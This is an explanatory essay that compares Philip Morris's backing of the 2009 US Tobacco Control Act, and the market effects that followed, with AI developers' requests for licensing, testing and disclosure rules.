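# Philip Morris's support for the 2009 Tobacco Control Act as an analogy for AI licensing

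## Why Philip Morris came to support FDA regulation

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 (the 2009 Act) put cigarettes and other tobacco products under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Philip Morris USA (Philip Morris), the Altria subsidiary that makes Marlboro for the American market, backed the law. It had about half of that market at the time. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro abroad, has been a separate company since 2008. Philip Morris's main rivals opposed the law and predicted that it would lock in Marlboro's lead.

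Some AI companies have asked for licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to train or release certain AI models. Their critics cite Philip Morris's support for the Tobacco Control Act as a warning that market leaders ask for rules to shut out competitors. That is a claim about motive, and Philip Morris's motive is not obvious, because the company spent years fighting the FDA in court before asking Congress to put the agency in charge of regulating tobacco.

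### From lawsuit to law

Public health groups began petitioning the FDA to regulate cigarettes in the late 1970s. The agency declined until August 1996, when it claimed authority over nicotine as a drug and tobacco products as medical devices, and issued a rule restricting advertising to children. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued (McDaniel and Malone, 2005, *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*). In 1997, the large companies agreed with state attorneys general on a deal that would have given the FDA limited powers. Congress did not approve it, and a stricter Senate bill failed in 1998. That same year, Philip Morris and the three other major companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, an analysis of Philip Morris documents, describes this as the largest payment any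 industry had made to the public.

In March 2000 the Supreme Court sided with the tobacco companies in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, ruling that Congress had never meant the FDA to regulate tobacco. But Philip Morris had started to move toward supporting regulation a few weeks earlier. Steven Parrish, a senior vice president, told reporters that he could imagine "an appropriate way to regulate tobacco products", but added, according to California Healthline's *BIG TOBACCO I*, that the company would not drop its suit.

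Nine years of failed bills followed. In 2004 the Senate attached an FDA bill by Mike DeWine, a Republican, and Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, to a corporate tax bill. House and Senate negotiators removed it on 6 October, and the Senate passed it again on its own four days later, according to the Congressional Research Service report *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Feder, 2004). It still did not become law. The House passed a version in July 2008 although the Bush administration opposed it, according to a later edition of the report. The Obama administration supported the bill. The House passed it by 298 to 112 on 2 April 2009 and the Senate by 79 to 17 on 11 June, according to American Medical News (2009). The House accepted the Senate's text the next day by 307 to 97; 70 Republicans voted in favour and 90 against, according to The Washington Times (2009). Barack Obama signed it the same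 month.

### Why a company might want regulation

Economists have several explanations for why a company would ask to be regulated. The best known is regulatory capture, in which an interest group, usually the regulated industry, shapes a law or an agency to serve itself rather than the public. George Stigler, the economist most associated with the idea, argued in 1971 that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. Barker applied this idea to Philip Morris in *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review comment from early 2009, using the railroads of the 1880s as a model. Railroad owners first resisted federal oversight, then decided it was coming anyway and worked to get a version they could accept. Barker thought Philip Morris might do even better than the railroads, because it also stood to gain on its competitors.

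Gaining on competitors in this way is called raising rivals' costs. A firm supports a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself. If compliance costs every cigarette maker the same fixed sum, a firm with half the market spreads that sum over ten times as many packs as a firm with 5 percent. Similarly, a limit on advertising hurts a well-known brand less than a brand trying to win away its customers. The market leader may therefore benefit overall from such a rule, even if the rule costs it a lot of money.

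The third idea concerns a firm's allies. The economist Bruce Yandle called a coalition "bootleggers and Baptists" when one group wants a rule on principle and another profits from it. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and which gave bootleggers a day without legal competition. The example doesn't require bribery or deception by anyone involved.

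Regulatory capture includes shaping a law to raise rivals' costs, to escape lawsuits, or to repair a company's reputation. Only the first of these motives is about competition. The difference matters a lot for the tobacco analogy because critics of AI licensing worry mostly about competition.

### What the company's papers show

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette makers to release millions of internal documents, so outsiders can check Philip Morris's motive against its own files to an unusual degree.

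The earliest relevant papers were written years before Philip Morris changed its position. In a 1995 paper titled "Mission", quoted in PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation*, company staff reasoned that some restrictions were inevitable and that "it's better to shape the agenda than to stand pat and fight". In a 1996 planning exercise called Project Sunrise, staff imagined a series of increasingly grim futures for the company and concluded that they should weaken the credibility of public health advocates and divide them. Josh Slavitt, a policy director, proposed building relationships with "moderate" anti-tobacco groups to disrupt the movement's unity. These plans targeted the anti-smoking movement and hardly concerned rival cigarette makers. PR Watch is openly hostile to the industry, but the quotations are damaging even without its commentary.

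Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, made the legal case for regulation in a confidential 23-page paper in October 1998. He feared that FDA jurisdiction under existing law "could ultimately lead to a new Prohibition", because the FDA must ban any drug or medical device that is not safe and effective, and no cigarette could pass that test. He compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol, gambling and fatty food, and found no case in which unelected officials could ban the product or order major changes to its design. Under what he called "sensible regulation", adults could continue to take the inherent risks of smoking, while the government kept them informed of those risks and made sure that manufacturers did not add to them. Anne Landman, a tobacco-documents researcher and a critic of the company, read the paper as a plan to preserve the status quo, which seems right. In 1999, while the lawsuit was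 still running, an internal presentation described it as "desirable to work with regulators" on open scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*.

McDaniel and Malone made the fullest study of these files. In the summer of 2004 they searched the public archive for Philip Morris documents dated from October 1998 onwards, starting with the terms "FDA", "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment" and then adding new ones. They retrieved more than 18,000 documents, judged about 3,000 relevant, and arranged those into a chronological case study.

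McDaniel and Malone's main finding is that Philip Morris wanted regulation chiefly to repair its reputation. In 1999 the company conceived a programme called "Societal Alignment" to make the public see it as a normal and responsible business, and Parrish told the board in March 2001 that FDA regulation was part of it. In a company poll that month, the share of people with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it favoured regulation. Executives cared about the company's reputation because a bad one hurt its share price, political influence and staff morale. It also hurt the company in court. McDaniel and Malone note that Philip Morris was defending itself against the Justice Department's racketeering suit by citing its support for the FDA as proof that it had changed. Executives also thought regulation inevitable and expected better terms from the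 Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

Philip Morris gave a different explanation in public. It had commissioned 12 focus groups to find out which reasons people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than ethical ones, and the company settled on stability, predictability and uniformity as its core message.

Competition comes up less often in these papers than the company's critics might expect, and rivals appear mostly as a contrast to Philip Morris. In a March 2001 memo obtained by Roll Call (*How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot*, 2004), public relations consultant John Brady wrote that the other companies' likely opposition gave Philip Morris "a chance to distinguish itself from its competitors as a good corporate citizen". A company lawyer told a member of Congress that the rivals' opposition was "actually a good thing" because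 it would keep the effort from looking pro-tobacco.

Journalists and analysts described a market motive more plainly. According to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Touts FDA Regulation of Cigarettes*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2003 that some executives had begun to wonder whether regulation could improve the industry's image, prevent harsher measures and "solidify the dominance of the company over its rivals". Restrictions had already helped the company in this last way. Philip Morris had fought the states' advertising limits before the 1998 settlement, but those limits had since become barriers that protected Marlboro's share. By 2003 the threat came from cheap brands such as Bronco and Roger. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris Image a Tough Sell* in December 2004 thought that compliance would burden small firms more and that Philip Morris would probably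 gain share, even if fewer people smoked.

The archive is a poor place to look for evidence of a competitive motive, though. One of the starting search terms was the name of the image programme, which biases the sample towards documents about image. Most of the relevant documents are from 2000 and 2001. At the time of the search, the archive held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, when the company was negotiating the bill that mattered. Lawyers at a firm with half the market also had good reason not to write down a plan to shut out its competitors. Even so, the best reading of the evidence is that reputation and legal exposure drove the change and that executives welcomed the competitive advantage, though the evidence that it was the main reason is thin.

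### How the company shaped the bill

Philip Morris's law firm, Arnold and Porter, drafted model legislation, and the company passed bill language to members of Congress. The company had given $8.1 million to the Republican Party and $1.4 million to Democrats between 1992 and 2001. To persuade Republicans who disliked regulation on principle, its lobbyists presented polls showing that the issue mattered to suburban swing voters.

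The condition the company pressed hardest was that an FDA bill keep the preemption clause in a 1965 law on cigarette labels. The clause overrides state law on the same matter, so states can't require their own warnings, and courts have read it as blocking some lawsuits for damages. In 2000 Senator Bill Frist's staff drafted an FDA bill that would have repealed the clause. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, told them that Philip Morris would do "everything in our power to kill this bill". The company's public white paper of March 2001 did not mention this condition.

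Philip Morris also wanted the FDA to have no power to remove nicotine entirely or to make cigarettes taste bad. It wanted to keep using the words "light" and "ultra light", and it wanted the agency to judge reduced-risk products by their benefit to the individual smoker, ignoring any effect on how many people smoked. Internally, it also aimed for text-only warnings covering a quarter of the pack. The 2009 Act instead called for large graphic warnings. That the company did not get everything it wanted counts against the idea that it dictated the law.

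For a while Philip Morris hid how closely it was involved. In June 2001 Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with a bill by Representative Tom Davis. Meanwhile the company's public relations firm appears to have been preparing Davis's talking points, his letter to colleagues and an op-ed in support of the same bill.

The Davis and Frist bills failed because they lacked the support of the health groups, so Philip Morris approached the groups itself. In November 2001 Parrish wrote to Scott Ballin, an anti-smoking advocate formerly at the American Heart Association, that the company wanted to talk. Talks with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the most prominent anti-smoking lobby in Washington, took place largely through DeWine's office, and both sides kept them secret from their closest allies. According to Roll Call, intermediaries set up the conference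 calls because neither side liked to phone the other. Philip Morris dropped its opposition to the 1996 rule on marketing to young people. The Campaign accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero, although many of its allies wanted the FDA to have those powers.

Tobacco farmers were the other group to win over. According to Convenience Store News' *R.J. Reynolds Lobbies Against Tobacco Bill*, the 2004 bill was paired with a buyout for them worth about $10 billion, which Philip Morris agreed to pay for as long as FDA regulation was included. Reynolds wanted taxpayers to fund the buyout, saying it could cover such a cost only by raising cigarette prices.

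### Who stood where

By February 2007, when the Senate's health committee held a hearing on the bill, an odd coalition supported it. The hearing record, *The Need for FDA Regulation of Tobacco* (Senate HELP Committee, 2007), lists letters of support from the American Medical Association, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics and Michael Szymanczyk, the chief executive of Philip Morris.

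Philip Morris publicly cited the need for national manufacturing standards and a level playing field against counterfeit and contraband cigarettes, as Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures* reported. Szymanczyk had also said in 2003 that without the FDA there was no "accepted and official external process to review our work".

The health groups argued that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that no federal agency could do anything about the product. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Testimony Before Senate HELP Committee in Support of FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* added that more than three quarters of voters supported the bill's main elements, such as limits on marketing to children. The groups compromised because they had watched tobacco bills fail for a decade, and Matt Myers, the Campaign's president, had concluded that none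 would pass without a change of strategy. Ballin said that those who hold out for a perfect bill are "never going to get it".

Yandle's phrase fits this coalition fairly well, except that his bootleggers and Baptists never need to meet, while Philip Morris and the health groups negotiated a text together. The health groups found the association hard to bear. When an Altria executive said in October 2004 that the company had "partnered with" four of them, activists flooded the groups with angry e-mails. The groups' leaders wrote to Altria's chairman to demand that the company stop "trying to borrow legitimacy" from them, and Parrish apologised.

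Others in public health thought the groups had made a bad bargain. Michael Siegel of Boston University told Roll Call that the only reason to put compromises in the bill was to appease Philip Morris. He later pointed out to the Senate committee that the bill's supporters had never estimated how many lives it would save. Joel Nitzkin, who chaired the tobacco task force of the American Association of Public Health Physicians, called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris" in an interview that Landman quotes. He objected that it protected products already on sale and made it harder to introduce newer ones that might do less harm. Malone, co-author of the archive study, gave a more general warning in UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). In the company's own research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes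 can be safe.

R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, led the manufacturers' opposition from the start. Lorillard, which joined later, had still not taken a position in the spring of 2008, according to CorpWatch's *US: Reynolds Ads Oppose Move to Regulate Tobacco*. In June 2009, the Associated Press (2009) reported that Philip Morris's chief rivals opposed the bill because FDA limits on new products would lock in Philip Morris's share of the market.

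### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

The rivals' argument is remembered mainly through two versions of a nickname for the bill. The version in the hearing record is "Marlboro Protection Act", which Alan Blum, a physician who directs a centre for the study of tobacco at the University of Alabama, suggested to the Senate committee on 27 February 2007. In a written submission, he objected that the bill would hold new and possibly less harmful products to strict standards that Marlboro and other existing cigarettes would not have to meet. Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming adopted the phrase when the committee approved the bill, in *HELP Committee Passes a "Marlboro Protection Act"*.

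The nickname "Marlboro Monopoly Act" dates from 2004 or earlier. The earliest named user is a Ms Dawson, senior vice president for government affairs at R.J. Reynolds, Philip Morris's largest competitor. She made it the title of an op-ed, The New York Sun's *Marlboro Monopoly Act*, while Congress was weighing the House and Senate buyout bills between July and October 2004. She already called it the bill's nickname, so she may not have coined it, and the first use is untraceable. Roll Call attributed the phrase to Reynolds itself in October 2004. Siegel used it on his blog on 16 May 2005, in The Rest of the Story's *Statement by R.J. Reynolds Supports Assertion that FDA Legislation Would Destroy Harm Reduction Efforts* (2005), and cited another Reynolds executive's complaint about frozen market shares as support. The earliest known users were lobbying for Reynolds, and the public health critics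 either picked up the phrase from them or arrived at it separately.

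## How the Act's rules could protect the market leader, and what they did

In the spring of 2009, Philip Morris had about 51% of the American cigarette market and Reynolds American, the parent of R.J. Reynolds, had about 28%, according to *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris* (Higgins, 2009). Vince Willmore of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded that the bill might strengthen Philip Morris, but he called the effect on market shares speculative and said that shrinking the total market mattered more. Altria denied that any one company would gain.

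### Advertising limits

The 2009 Act put into force the marketing restrictions the FDA had tried to impose in 1996. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* lists the main ones: no brand sponsorship of sports or entertainment events, no outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, and no colour or pictures in most advertisements that young people might see.

Reynolds thought these limits could favour the established brand. Its spokeswoman, Maura Payne, told Higgins that when companies can communicate less with customers, "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place". Reynolds and several other companies challenged the restrictions in court in August 2009, and Philip Morris did not join them. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the ban on colour and pictures but upheld the ban on sponsorship.

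The Act probably changed less about advertising than Reynolds feared. The 1998 settlement with the states had already ended billboards, transit advertising, cartoon characters and branded merchandise. In 2001 the Supreme Court had stopped Massachusetts from going further, and Barker doubted that the FDA could do much more without violating the First Amendment. He also pointed out that less advertising would probably mean fewer smokers, so Philip Morris could gain market share and still sell fewer cigarettes. He ended up calling the split between the companies a mystery.

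### Review of new products

The rivals complained mainly about premarket review, which requires the FDA to authorise a new product before anyone may sell it. Under *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, a tobacco product is new if it was not on the American market on 15 February 2007. A modified version of an old product also counts as new, even if only one ingredient changed. The manufacturer must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must weigh the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that non-users will start, and it has 180 days to decide.

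Cigarettes on sale by the cut-off date are grandfathered, so they need no review. New products that closely resemble old ones can take an easier route, called substantial equivalence. The FDA clears such a product if it has the same characteristics as one already legally sold, or if the differences do not "raise different questions of public health".

These rules favour cigarettes that resemble those sold in 2007, whoever makes them, so Camel got the same exemption as Marlboro. Philip Morris stood to gain more only because it had the largest market share to protect and its rivals needed new products to take customers from it. A cigarette designed to be much less harmful would also have trouble qualifying as equivalent to an old one.

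In practice the FDA reviewed new products very slowly. *New Tobacco Products* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that manufacturers had filed 3,788 equivalence reports by January 2013. The FDA made its first six decisions in late June 2013, clearing two products and refusing four. It was still hiring and training reviewers, and it kept having to ask manufacturers for missing information. It was not short of money, having spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected in fees by the end of September 2012.

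How much the delay hurt a company depended on when it had launched its product. The Act let products introduced after the 2007 cut-off stay on sale if their makers filed an equivalence report by 22 March 2011. According to FDA (2018), manufacturers filed nearly 3,600 of these reports, almost all in the last few days. By March 2018 the agency had cleared 107 of the products and ordered 84 off the market, and manufacturers had withdrawn 847 reports. The FDA then stopped reviewing about 1,500 of the remaining reports, and the products they covered could stay on sale. In many cases the only change to the product was a switch to fire-safe paper.

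Products that missed the deadline had to wait for permission, and manufacturers filed more than 2,500 reports for them. The FDA cleared 601, refused 202 and turned away 288 without a full review, while manufacturers withdrew nearly 900. This was a substantial barrier to new cigarettes, but the totals do not separate Philip Morris's applications from its rivals', so they cannot show that the barrier favoured the company.

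One episode suggests that the rules may have protected Philip Morris. In September 2015 the FDA ordered a major company, R.J. Reynolds, to stop selling certain cigarettes for the first time. The order covered a Camel, a Vantage and two Pall Mall products, according to WNYC's *FDA Orders 4 Cigarette Products Pulled From The Market* (2015). Earlier orders had applied to much smaller firms. But Reynolds had many other cigarettes to sell, so losing four of them can't have changed the market much.

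### Compliance costs and user fees

Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. Suppose, for illustration, that Americans buy 10 billion packs a year and that every manufacturer must spend $50 million a year on laboratories, lawyers and record-keeping. Suppose also that the FDA collects $500 million a year in user fees, charged to manufacturers in proportion to their market share.

| Illustrative figures | Firm with 50% of sales | Firm with 2% of sales |
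|---|---|---|
| Packs sold | 5 billion | 200 million |
| Fixed compliance cost | $50 million | $50 million |
| Compliance cost per pack | 1 cent | 25 cents |
| User fee | $250 million | $10 million |
| User fee per pack | 5 cents | 5 cents |

The smaller firm pays 25 times as much per pack for compliance, and that ratio would be the same whatever the fixed cost. If it competes on price, it may not be able to pass on the extra 24 cents. In practice, compliance costs are not all fixed, because a company with many products has more applications to prepare, but the small firm is still likely to pay more per pack.

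User fees do not have this effect. FDA's *Section 919 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* sets the total for each year ($712 million since 2019) and forbids the agency to charge any company more than its percentage share. In an example from GAO's *Tobacco User Fees* (2019), a manufacturer with half of the cigarette market would pay half of the cigarette fees. If Philip Morris had wanted the fees to burden its small competitors, a flat charge per company would have worked far better.

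Cigarette companies also help pay for the review of competing products. FDA's *Tobacco User Fees* lists six classes of product whose makers must pay fees, and e-cigarettes are not among them. The first Trump administration's 2020 budget proposed adding them.

### Limits on what the FDA can do

The Act bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes, requiring a prescription for them, or reducing their nicotine to zero. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, described these limits and the Act's benefits a few weeks after it passed. They did not think the limits gave the industry a fundamental long-term advantage, and were more worried about the procedure for setting product standards. The FDA must first consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it would create a large demand for contraband, and they expected companies to sue over both points.

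Protection from a ban is worth most to the company that sells the most cigarettes. But it doesn't help Marlboro compete with Camel, because it helps the whole industry survive.

The exemption for menthol is an even clearer case. The Act banned cigarette flavours such as strawberry, chocolate and coffee but not menthol, although about 70% of the cigarettes African Americans smoked were menthol. Lorillard, which opposed the bill, owned the leading menthol brand, Newport. The FDA kept the power to ban menthol later and proposed to do so under President Biden. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal soon after taking office in 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations*.

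Preemption also helped all national manufacturers. Under *Section 916 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, states may not set their own product standards or run their own premarket review, though they may still require fire-safe cigarettes. A company selling in every state therefore has to meet only one set of design rules. Glantz and colleagues considered the loss of state power over product standards serious, because states had adopted fire-safety standards while the industry was blocking federal action.

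### Marlboro's share and profits since 2009

Any protection the Act gave Philip Morris's lead was limited. Marlboro had about 42% of the cigarette market in 2009 and stayed between 42% and 44% for most of the next decade. Its share then fell to 40.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to AlphaStreet, and 39.5% a year later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). Philip Morris's total share fell from 51% in 2009 to roughly 46% by 2024.

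Smokers short of money have been moving to discount brands, which compliance costs should have hurt most. Marlboro has continued to gain share among premium cigarettes. It had 60% of that segment in the third quarter of 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Altria Group Inc Earnings*.

The company's American cigarette shipments have also fallen, by 8.2% in the third quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier and by an estimated 4% in the same quarter of 2026. Its profits have held up. Zacks' *MO Expands Smokeable Margins to 64% as Cigarette Volumes Fall 9%* (2025) reports that smokeable products made an adjusted operating profit of $2.96 billion in the third quarter of 2025, with a margin of 64.4%, mainly because the company raised prices.

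Philip Morris's profit margin is better evidence of entrenchment than its market share. A company can keep raising prices while demand falls only if its customers have few attractive alternatives, and the Act made it harder to launch new ones. But nicotine is addictive and Marlboro's customers were loyal long before 2009, so the company might have had similar pricing power without the Act.

The Act's effect is hard to separate from other causes. The 1998 settlement had already restricted advertising. In April 2009, two months before Obama signed the Act, the federal tax on a pack rose from 39 cents to $1.01. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, which made the industry more concentrated for reasons that had little to do with the FDA. Smoking had also been declining for decades. The Act may have kept Marlboro's share stable in the 2010s by freezing the market, but a strong brand in a declining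 business would also be expected to hold its share.

### E-cigarettes

Premarket review mattered much more for e-cigarettes. The Act originally covered cigarettes, smokeless tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco, and the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes in 2016. The cut-off date remained 15 February 2007, when hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States, so their makers had almost no older products to grandfather or use for comparison. Nearly every e-cigarette had to pass the full public health test, while the cigarettes it competed with did not. This comes closest to what the Act's critics had predicted, although the rule protected cigarettes in general rather than Marlboro in particular.

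By a court-ordered deadline in September 2020, companies had applied to sell more than six million products, most of them e-cigarette liquids and devices. In *The Regulatory Capture of FDA's Tobacco Policy* (2024), Weiss counted 23 e-cigarette authorisations, six of them held by one company, NJOY.

Altria tried to enter this market by buying stakes in e-cigarette companies. In December 2018 it paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, then the market leader. By the end of 2022 it valued the stake at $250 million, and it gave it up in March 2023. Three months later it bought NJOY for about $2.75 billion. NJOY sold much less than Juul, but it had FDA authorisation, and the FDA also authorised its menthol products in 2024, as ESM Magazine's *Altria Posts Better-Than-Expected Q3 Results on Robust Demand for Vapes, Nicotine Pouches* reported. In 2025 a trade ruling over Juul's patents barred imports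 of NJOY's main device. Being able to afford a rival that has already passed review gives a large company an advantage over a start-up, but Altria has so far gained little from it.

Many sellers ignored the law. Reynolds estimates the American market for unlicensed vapes, mostly from China, at about $9.4 billion, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Senators Press Altria, Reynolds Over Lobbying*. Altria attributed its falling cigarette shipments in 2025 mainly to disposable vapes and tight household budgets. The review requirement therefore held back the companies that obeyed it, while sellers that ignored it took much of the market. The large tobacco companies complained about this for years, and some threatened to launch unlicensed products.

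In May 2026 the FDA changed its policy with new guidance that lets some manufacturers sell vapes and nicotine pouches while their applications are pending. The government has also stepped up enforcement against illicit vapes. Altria called the guidance an important step towards a legal, regulated market. By the third quarter its management reported that cigarette sales were falling more slowly, mainly because fewer smokers were moving to illicit vapes.

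The new policy could bring hundreds of products onto the market, so it is not simply a barrier to entry, but it favours companies that can afford to prepare an application, especially if the FDA removes everyone else's products. The way the policy came about also looks bad. KFF Health News reports that Reynolds gave $5 million to a political committee supporting President Trump a week before the guidance appeared, and that the White House had repeatedly intervened in the approval process. Mitch Zeller, a former head of the FDA's tobacco centre, called the guidance "blatantly illegal". The White House said it based its policy on evidence that vapes and pouches help adults quit smoking.

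### The case for the Act

The health groups may still have been right to support the bill. The Act gave the FDA authority over cigarettes and a steady source of money. It restricted marketing to young people and removed most flavours from cigarettes. It also ended the federal ban on state and local advertising rules, and confirmed that states may restrict or prohibit tobacco sales. Massachusetts and California have since banned the sale of menthol cigarettes, which the FDA has not managed to do.

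About one American adult in five smoked in 2009, and by 2022 fewer than one in eight did. Among high school students, the share fell from about 17% to 2%. The Act deserves only part of the credit, because taxes rose, many young people took up vaping instead, and smoking had been declining since long before the Act. But Willmore's standard in 2009 was the size of the total market, and by that standard the results have been good.

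### Two accounts of capture

Glantz and colleagues thought the health groups had settled for too little, and called the result "an insurance policy for the industry's future". They argued that even a perfect law would help Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company led the market. They also objected to giving the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee when the courts had just upheld a racketeering judgment against the companies. The negotiators had agreed the bill's basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and the groups did not ask for more after Obama won.

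Weiss agrees that an interest group captured the FDA but blames a different one. He argues that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm and several allied groups used millions of dollars from Bloomberg Philanthropies to turn the agency against e-cigarettes. In doing so, he says, they abandoned an earlier consensus that smokers who can't quit should have access to less harmful products.

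Weiss became NJOY's general counsel in 2012, served on its board, was briefly its interim president, and stayed until May 2023, just before Altria bought the company. He discloses these jobs in his first footnote. His argument also has a gap, since the FDA had its own reasons to be careful. By January 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, an outbreak of lung injuries associated with vaping had hospitalised 2,711 people and killed 60, although investigators linked most of the cases to an additive in cannabis vapes. An outside review of the FDA's tobacco centre in 2022 found that the centre spent its time reacting to pressure from health advocates and the industry.

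The two accounts can be reconciled. Health groups that wanted strict review of e-cigarettes were also unintentionally protecting cigarettes from a competitor. Philip Morris could benefit from this without controlling the FDA, as long as the law exempted its existing products and the agency was slow to approve new ones.

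## What AI companies have asked for, and how critics use the tobacco case

The nearest AI equivalent of the FDA's premarket review is licensing, but AI companies have also asked for much weaker rules, and critics often treat all these requests as the same. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish its safety plans and report accidents. A testing rule requires it to submit its models for examination, and may come with a government power to block dangerous ones. Under licensing, a developer can't release a model until the agency approves it, whereas a power to block lets the developer go ahead unless the agency acts.

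### OpenAI and Microsoft ask for licensing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for AI licensing on 16 May 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. He wanted an agency that would license AI systems "above a crucial threshold of capabilities" and could take a licence away. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Senator John Kennedy suggested that Altman might run the agency himself, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" that a company was pleading for regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed this, reprinting the remark under a heading that defined "historic" as "it happens frequently".

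Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, backed the idea later that month. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* quotes its president, Brad Smith, comparing it to a driving licence: "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license". Microsoft also proposed that the most capable models should run only in licensed data centres. Microsoft rents out data centres, so this requirement could have brought it business directly. Google asked for regulation only in general terms.

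The fullest case for licensing at the time came in July 2023, in the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Several of its two dozen authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though they did not write on their employers' behalf. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models (the most capable models of their time), registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were building, and some way of enforcing the standards. One enforcement option was to require a licence to deploy a model. The paper was more cautious about licensing the training of models. Its authors, including those who worked at AI companies, also warned that companies could capture such a regime and that it could reduce competition.

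### OpenAI changes its mind

OpenAI's support for binding rules weakened when California's legislature considered SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, but they would not have needed permission to release one. OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accused much of the tech industry of undermining even this narrow measure.

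In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws, combined with a voluntary partnership between developers and the government. Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China, and asked lawmakers not to let ill-considered rules slow American companies, according to Fortune (2025). Thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes a summary in which he calls proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". Asked whether the government's standards institute should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it." Marcus, who had sat beside him in 2023, called this an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*.

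The reversal weakens the claim that OpenAI wanted licensing in order to shut out competitors. A barrier to entry would have been worth more to it in 2025, when cheap Chinese models had begun to compete with its own, than in 2023. Philip Morris, by comparison, kept supporting FDA regulation through nine years of failed bills. Other explanations for OpenAI's position have little to do with rivals. Altman may have been sincere in 2023 and later found licensing inconvenient, or he may have asked for it mainly to make OpenAI look responsible.

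By 2026 Altman was asking for rules again, but different ones. In the Financial Times he proposed an American-led international body to set standards for safety testing. He has compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and sets standards but does not license reactors. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, liked the idea but acknowledged that Altman runs a company the body would set standards for. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed on regulation. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said everyone at the frontier now accepted that third parties should test AI systems.

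### Anthropic moves towards binding rules

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, moved in the opposite direction. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047 by dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and punishing companies for actual harm rather than for flawed safety plans. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. A company that wanted a regulator in order to keep competitors out would be unlikely to ask the state to drop the agency.

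Anthropic preferred disclosure rules. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, the replacement for the vetoed bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic also supported similar laws in New York and Illinois and called for a federal transparency standard, as Amodei recounts in an essay of 10 June 2026.

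In the same essay, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". His model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Anthropic published an Advanced AI Framework with the essay. According to The Decoder, it calls for qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. Under the framework, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

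Read literally, the comparison with the FAA implies licensing, because an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified the design. The bill Anthropic then drafted does not go as far as licensing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October 2026. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would have to report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

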